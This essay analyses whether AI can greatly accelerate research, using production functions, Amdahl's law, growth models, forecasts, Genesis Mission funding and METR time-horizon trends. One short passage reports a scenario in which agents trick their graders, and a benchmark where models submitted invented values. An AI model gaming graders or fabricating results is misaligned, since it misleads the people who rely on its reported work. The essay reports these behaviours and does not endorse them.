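output = 2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*)

If the amounts of thinking (*T*) and experimentation (*E*) both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Unlimited thinking would only double output, because the amount of experimentation stays the same.

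According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a laboratory kept spending the same amount on AI and got 13 times as much thinking each year as the year before, its output would rise by 86 percent in the first year but only 7 percent in the second.

The harmonic mean is only one possibility. The next table compares it with three others, starting again with one unit of each input.

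| Production function | How well thinking replaces experiments | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two inputs | Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | Poorly | 1.98 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | Fairly well | 10 | No limit |
| Ordinary average | Completely | 50.5 | No limit |

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that most research is close to the harmonic mean. He cites an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated the relationship in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found the median field at about the harmonic mean. However, that study looked at teams of different people, and AI might combine with people differently. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a large regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics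 has not advanced at anything like that rate.

The doubling assumes that the laboratory doesn't spend the money it saves. If half its budget went on thinking and thinking became free, it could pay for twice as many experiments, and output would quadruple. In general, when a laboratory can move its money freely, the harmonic mean gives a gain of one divided by the *square* of the share of costs that remains.

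Jones uses this model to estimate how much more progress research could make for the same money. Researchers' pay is about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings make up the rest. The table applies his formula to an AI with unlimited productivity at every task it takes over. In the middle column, these other inputs also become unlimited. In the last column, half of them stay as they are, because AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a supply of mice.

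| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Gain if all other inputs become unlimited | Gain if half of them stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |

A tenfold gain requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks in the first case and nearly 80 percent in the second. Taking over more tasks therefore matters more than excelling at a few. But the formula measures progress per dollar, and some steps, such as waiting for mice to age, take the same time however much a laboratory spends.

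### Making each experiment count

The calculation so far assumes that every experiment is equally useful. If better planning makes each one five times as informative, *E* in the harmonic mean is effectively five times as large, and the maximum speedup with unlimited thinking rises from 2 to 10.

Choosing tests well can greatly speed up research, even when each test takes just as long. For example, suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium. Each test takes a week, so testing the compounds one at a time takes about 512 weeks on average. The chemist could instead mix half of them together, see whether the mixture kills the bacterium, and repeat the process with whichever half contains the active compound. This finds the compound in ten tests, or ten weeks.

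A still cleverer chemist finishes in one week. She gives each compound a different ten-digit number made of zeros and ones. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is one, the second contains every compound whose second digit is one, and so on. She tests all ten mixtures at once, and the ones that kill show which digits of the right compound's number are ones. Better thinking has made the experiments about fifty times as informative and removed the need to do them in sequence.

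After that, better planning can't reduce the number of tests. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and nine only 512, so no design can guarantee success with nine tests. To do better, the chemist needs prior knowledge that rules out some of the compounds, or an instrument that gives more than a yes or no. With one that could distinguish 32 results, the chemist might need only two tests.

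Real experiments are messier because compounds interact, tests give wrong answers and the right compound may not be in the collection. Still, savings on this scale do occur. The robot scientist before Adam chose its yeast experiments so well that they cost about a hundredth as much as randomly chosen ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI mainly as a better way to search through huge numbers of combinations. They expect the benefits to vary by field and by stage of research, with strong tools for design and weaker ones for generating questions.

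### Ideas are getting harder to find

Even if AI multiplies the amount of research, progress may not speed up as much. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort had risen substantially across many industries while results per researcher had fallen sharply. By the time of the study, doubling computer chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

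Economists capture this with an *idea production function*:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>φ</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and the larger φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, each doubling of technology requires nearly nine times the research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate.

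The next table shows the effect of a sudden jump in research effort. It assumes that technology has been growing by 1 percent a year, that researchers don't duplicate work (λ = 1), and that effort keeps growing at its old rate after the jump.

| Jump in research effort | Years of ordinary progress in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 2 times | 18 |
| 10 times | 49 |
| 60 times | 100 |
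| 1,000 times | 189 |

Ten times the research effort gives about five times the progress, because the easier ideas run out. Making a century of progress in a decade takes sixty times the effort. These figures are for the whole economy, and biology could be easier or harder, but they suggest that such a speedup is possible if research effort rises enough.

Research effort also includes experiments, however. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold but the number of experiments stays the same, effort can at most double under the simple harmonic mean, which would mean about 18 years of progress in ten.

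*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, emphasises a different obstacle, arguing that ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation. The number of researchers has already grown enormously without an obvious acceleration in economic growth. If implementation is the main problem, an AI that produces more ideas will only add to the number waiting to be implemented.

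### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that computers calculate very quickly but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up a lot only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Their key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. It is 0 when nothing can replace anything else, 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the geometric mean. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, then

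economic output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider an AI that is infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output would rise by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

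The assumption that nothing else changes is important. Erdil and Besiroglu assume the opposite, that all the workers and equipment AI frees up can move to the tasks it can't do. The table compares the two assumptions when AI is infinitely productive at 90 percent of tasks.

| | Nobody and nothing moves | Everyone and everything moves |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 2.7 times the output | 27 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

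This table shows much of the difference between modest and explosive forecasts. The truth must be somewhere in between, because people can retrain but a data centre can't become a hospital. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that infinite productivity is an exaggeration and an increase spread over many decades might never look like an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate automation over time. In their model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and this produces more ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, economic growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

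No real economy can have infinite income, so the second result mainly means that the model has stopped being useful by that point. The first result relies on shaky data. To measure past automation, the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". The blog Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that automation will happen earlier than either scenario allows, but data on past automation can't settle whether that is right.

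### Could growth become explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising more than 30 percent in a year, which would double the economy about every two and a half years. Their main argument, like Binder's, assumes that AI can do all human work, so the economy can build its own workers.

In the model, growth keeps accelerating if doubling everything the economy can build more than doubles its output. Output is *A* × *K*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β measures how much output rises as machines are added. If β is 0.8, twice as many machines produce 1.74 times the output. Doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of 1.25, using the 0.32 estimate. Together they multiply output by 2.17, so each doubling makes a larger one possible. If β were 0.6, the same steps would multiply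 output by only 1.89, and growth wouldn't accelerate in this way, because that requires a β above 0.68.

Growth could also be explosive without better technology if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware and electricity to match one human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. But this leaves out the cost of a robot. Adding one at $30,000, the price Binder assumes, would raise the investment needed for that growth to about 43 percent of output. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40 percent.

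Both arguments hold only if AI replaces nearly all human labour, including physical labour, and if land, energy and regulation don't get in the way. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these three obstacles as serious objections. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the rewards of allowing it would be so large. But regulation that delayed it by a decade could still matter a great deal to someone waiting for a treatment.

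### Is research the most important thing to automate?

Erdil doesn't think research would be the main source of this growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will matter more by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development (R&D), and about half of the total to workers having more equipment. If AI made R&D contribute ten times as much and nothing else changed, growth would rise to 5.5 percent a year, less than three times its old rate.

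Even if all improvements in technology came from R&D, Epoch's figures imply that doubling R&D would raise output by about 23 percent, compared with 52 percent for doubling labour.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many other jobs before it can do everything a scientist does. They reviewed a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs as well.

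This is a good argument about laboratory science, but the opposite has happened in mathematics. AI has proved famous conjectures while still failing at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will differ in this way, depending on how easily researchers can check their results.

Economic output is also a poor measure of the progress Amodei predicts, which includes advances like a cure for a rare cancer that might add almost nothing to output. Broad automation would help medicine too, by making laboratories, equipment and trials cheaper, so the two views are more compatible than they first appear.

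### Can AI find a way around the bottlenecks?

Optimists reply to all these formulas that the slow steps won't stay the same. Amdahl's law takes as given the share of a project that can be sped up, but a clever enough AI could increase that share. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave this possibility out. They estimate how much AI could speed up today's research methods and don't try to predict whether simulations might replace biological experiments.

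A small change in method can matter more than a large increase in thinking speed. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of thinking and six years of slow tests. AI that does the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the programme to just over six years, the same 1.66-fold speed-up as before. If AI also finds a way to do half of the slow testing in a tenth of the time, the programme takes about 3.3 years, a threefold speed-up. Making the thinking another 100 times as fast would save only two more weeks.

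Some bottlenecks look fairly easy to reduce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of AI that searches health records for patients who qualify for a trial, which could shorten recruitment without any new biology. Others depend on people's consent. An AI can propose a better approval process, for example, but people have to adopt it. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes legal and institutional limits as more binding than Amodei does and predicts slower progress as a result.

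New methods also need checking before anyone can rely on them. If it takes five years to validate the faster test in the example, a programme that waits for it will finish after about 8.3 years, more than two years later than one that starts at once with the old tests. Programmes that begin after those five years will each save 2.7 years.

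## Who expects such acceleration, and by when?

People who forecast faster research often predict different things. Amodei expects biology and medicine to move about ten times as fast once powerful AI exists. In 2024, he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. The US government's Genesis Mission has a smaller goal, which is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who leads it (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026).

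The *Nobel Turing Challenge* calls for AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, which is a goal for quality rather than speed. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published a simple model that predicts when AI will do nearly all AI research. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will take decades to spread.

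| Who | What would change | By how much | By when | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Progress in biology and medicine | About 10 times as fast | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives |
| Genesis Mission | Productivity of US research | 2 times | About 2036 | Congress pays for it |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | Discoveries AI can make | Nobel quality | 2050 | Researchers combine the parts of an AI scientist |
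| Kwa | AI's share of AI research | 99% | About 2032 | The simple model holds |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's effect on the economy and society | Large, as with electricity | Over decades | Organisations change how they work |

### When would Amodei's ten years begin?

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a study of possible futures for European decision-makers, lists 2026–2027 as Amodei's expected date for powerful AI. If it arrived in 2027, the 50 to 100 years of progress he predicts would be complete between 2032 and 2037.

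As of early December 2026, public models don't meet Amodei's definition. AI has proved conjectures that the best mathematicians couldn't, but Epoch found that no model did its researchers' work to the standard Epoch expects of employees. Amodei gave 2026 only as an early possibility, so this doesn't refute him. But AI is overtaking experts in some fields long before others, which makes his forecast harder to check. People could agree about every test result and still disagree by several years about when his period of 5 to 10 years began.

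### Is the Nobel Turing Challenge ahead of schedule?

King thinks science suits AI because a scientific problem requires only limited context, and because nature, unlike a business rival or an enemy, isn't trying to deceive. In his view, AI can already handle the separate parts of science, and the remaining problem is to integrate them. But he also lists areas where people are still better, including practical experimental know-how and spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. His optimism is therefore much better supported for reasoning and analysis than for research taste.

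It's also unclear what would count as success. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of AlphaFold's creators, but people had chosen the problem and the training data. Nobel committees often wait decades before honouring a discovery, so a prize would be a slow test. An AI could also make one brilliant discovery without changing the general pace of science.

### Twofold and tenfold

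President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The department had counted 297 first-year projects by October 2026. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulation of the SPARC machine, called a digital twin, to plan and improve its operation. Others will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size, manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and let AI run particle accelerators.

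Many of these projects build tools that other scientists could use, and Amodei expects the largest gains to come from such tools. But the department announced the first of these projects only in July, and the number of projects doesn't show how productive they are.

Doubling productivity would fall far short of Amodei's forecast. If productivity rose steadily and doubled over ten years, with spending unchanged, the decade would bring about 14 years of progress at today's pace, compared with 100 at Amodei's rate.

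Even so, doubling research productivity would be a remarkable achievement. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, it would fall to 59 percent of today's level in a decade. To reach double today's level by then, the mission would have to raise productivity to 3.4 times what it would otherwise have been. The country spends about a trillion dollars a year on research and development, so a 1 percent improvement would be worth $10 billion a year.

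Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil also expects a much larger gain, a hundredfold acceleration of research. By Amdahl's law, this would require speeding up work that accounts for at least 99 percent of a project's time. That is possible for some simulations but not for a drug trial or a fusion plant.

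### Who pays for the Genesis Mission?

In November 2026, Gil said the Genesis Mission was making good progress but was "limited by funding". Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that he called it a decade-long project that can't reach the scale he wants without Congress. He also said preparing existing datasets for AI would still take a huge amount of work.

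| Source of support | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Committed as computing power, access to models and similar help |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate committee's draft for Genesis-related work | Up to about $468 million | Not yet law |

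Much of the companies' support can't be spent on laboratory equipment. For example, the American Institute of Physics reports that Google's contribution is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

Most of the public money isn't new. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* says that most of the Energy Department's early funding for the mission came from its regular budget, including money for work already under way.

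Some scientists say Genesis is taking money from their research. The petition *Support for research in nuclear physics* says researchers had learned to expect cuts of a third to most research budgets in their field for the 2026 fiscal year. It suggests this was because the department gave priority to running its facilities and Congress had provided no separate money for Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds.

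The two sides may partly be describing the same budget in different ways. Putting an existing AI project under the Genesis name takes money from nobody, but a physics group that loses a third of its budget has to drop some of its work. The petition presents its explanation as a concern and doesn't trace the spending. But Gil's own request for more money supports the petition's point that the mission needs separate funding.

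Cuts to experiments could also work against the mission's goal. In the harmonic-mean model of research, if experimentation falls by a third, even unlimited thinking raises output by only a third instead of doubling it. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, says in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and can't substitute for the work of other agencies.

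### When will capable agents arrive?

The best evidence on this comes from METR's measurements of *time horizons*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

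Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table extends both rates from that point.

| Length of task | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
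|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

These dates are for when AI succeeds half the time. In the 2025 study, the horizon for succeeding 80 percent of the time was about one-fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, AI would reach 80 percent reliability about eight months later at the faster rate.

Very long tasks are also hard to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Extending the trend to a year of work therefore goes far beyond the data.

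Kwa forecasts near-total automation of AI research in about 2032, later than the table might suggest. That's reasonable, because an AI that completes year-long tasks half the time may still be unable to do 99 percent of a field's work. Recent forecasts of AI's software skills, however, have tended to be too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR says her January predictions felt much too conservative a month later.

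Survey forecasts have also moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The answers date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. Most of the biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted were more cautious, and other scientists who run experiments may be too.

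### Why software says less about laboratories

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in that time. The 2025 study also found that models did much worse on messier tasks. Tracing a failed experiment to a leaking gasket is a very messy task because nobody has written down that the gasket matters.

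A time horizon also measures how long a person would spend working on a task, not how long the task takes to finish. Setting up a yeast experiment might take an hour, but the yeast then grows for four days. An AI that can manage a hundred hours of setup still has to wait for the yeast to grow, and a hundred experiments take more than a year if each depends on the last.

Succeeding half the time is also less useful in a laboratory than in programming, because a coding agent can test its work and try again within minutes, while a failed mouse study may waste six months.

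Longer time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI will soon handle much of the planning, programming and data analysis in science. They support Amodei's view of how soon powerful AI could arrive more than his view of how fast biology would then advance.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies change a great deal, but through many separate steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use them. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the later steps.

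Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly forty years after the first central power stations opened. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit by itself. Owners had to redesign the building and the flow of work around many small motors, and managers and workers had to learn new methods.

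They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since people there need evidence that a system is reliable before they depend on it. Drug trials and the qualification of aircraft materials are good examples.

The argument is weaker for discovery. A few laboratories run by AI could find a new antibiotic even if every other laboratory carried on as before, and AI that can do a whole job may need less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Amodei also has a fair point that people generally adopt new treatments. But a cheaper manufacturing process or a new power station has to go through the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

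Another reason for doubt is that AI itself might stop improving much. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes such a plateau in one of its five scenarios. In that scenario, companies run short of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. Progress has nearly stalled by late 2026.

The scenario's description of models tricking graders has turned out to be realistic. In Discovered Materials' benchmark, for example, models submitted invented values. But METR's results show software skills improving faster than before, so the stall hasn't happened when the scenario predicted, though it still could later.

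The appliedAI Institute puts the chance that AI progress will accelerate over the 36 months from August 2026 at 45 percent. It gives a 50 percent chance that progress will continue at its recent pace and a 5 percent chance that it will plateau. These figures are its experts' judgements about AI's abilities, not forecasts of scientific output. Even if progress accelerates, the institute expects "scientific taste" to become a critical bottleneck. If progress plateaus, AI would still change many workplaces as organisations learned to use existing models.

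### Restrictions and delays

Scientists may also have to wait for permission to use AI that already exists. Methods for growing and altering viruses are useful to vaccine researchers and to anyone trying to start an epidemic, so AI companies limit the help their models give with dangerous biology. A filter that blocks harmful requests will also block some legitimate ones.

Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes could disrupt an agent that works for days. If it wrongly stopped one harmless request in 200, an agent that made 500 requests would have a 92 percent chance of at least one interruption. Companies could relax the filters for laboratories they have vetted, but that would help established institutions first, and small groups with unusual ideas might wait longer.

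Developers can also slow the models themselves. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

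Six weeks would matter little to a laboratory whose next experiment takes a year. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until its misuse filters improve. If the pause lasts, outside scientists could be left with models months behind those the company's own researchers can use.
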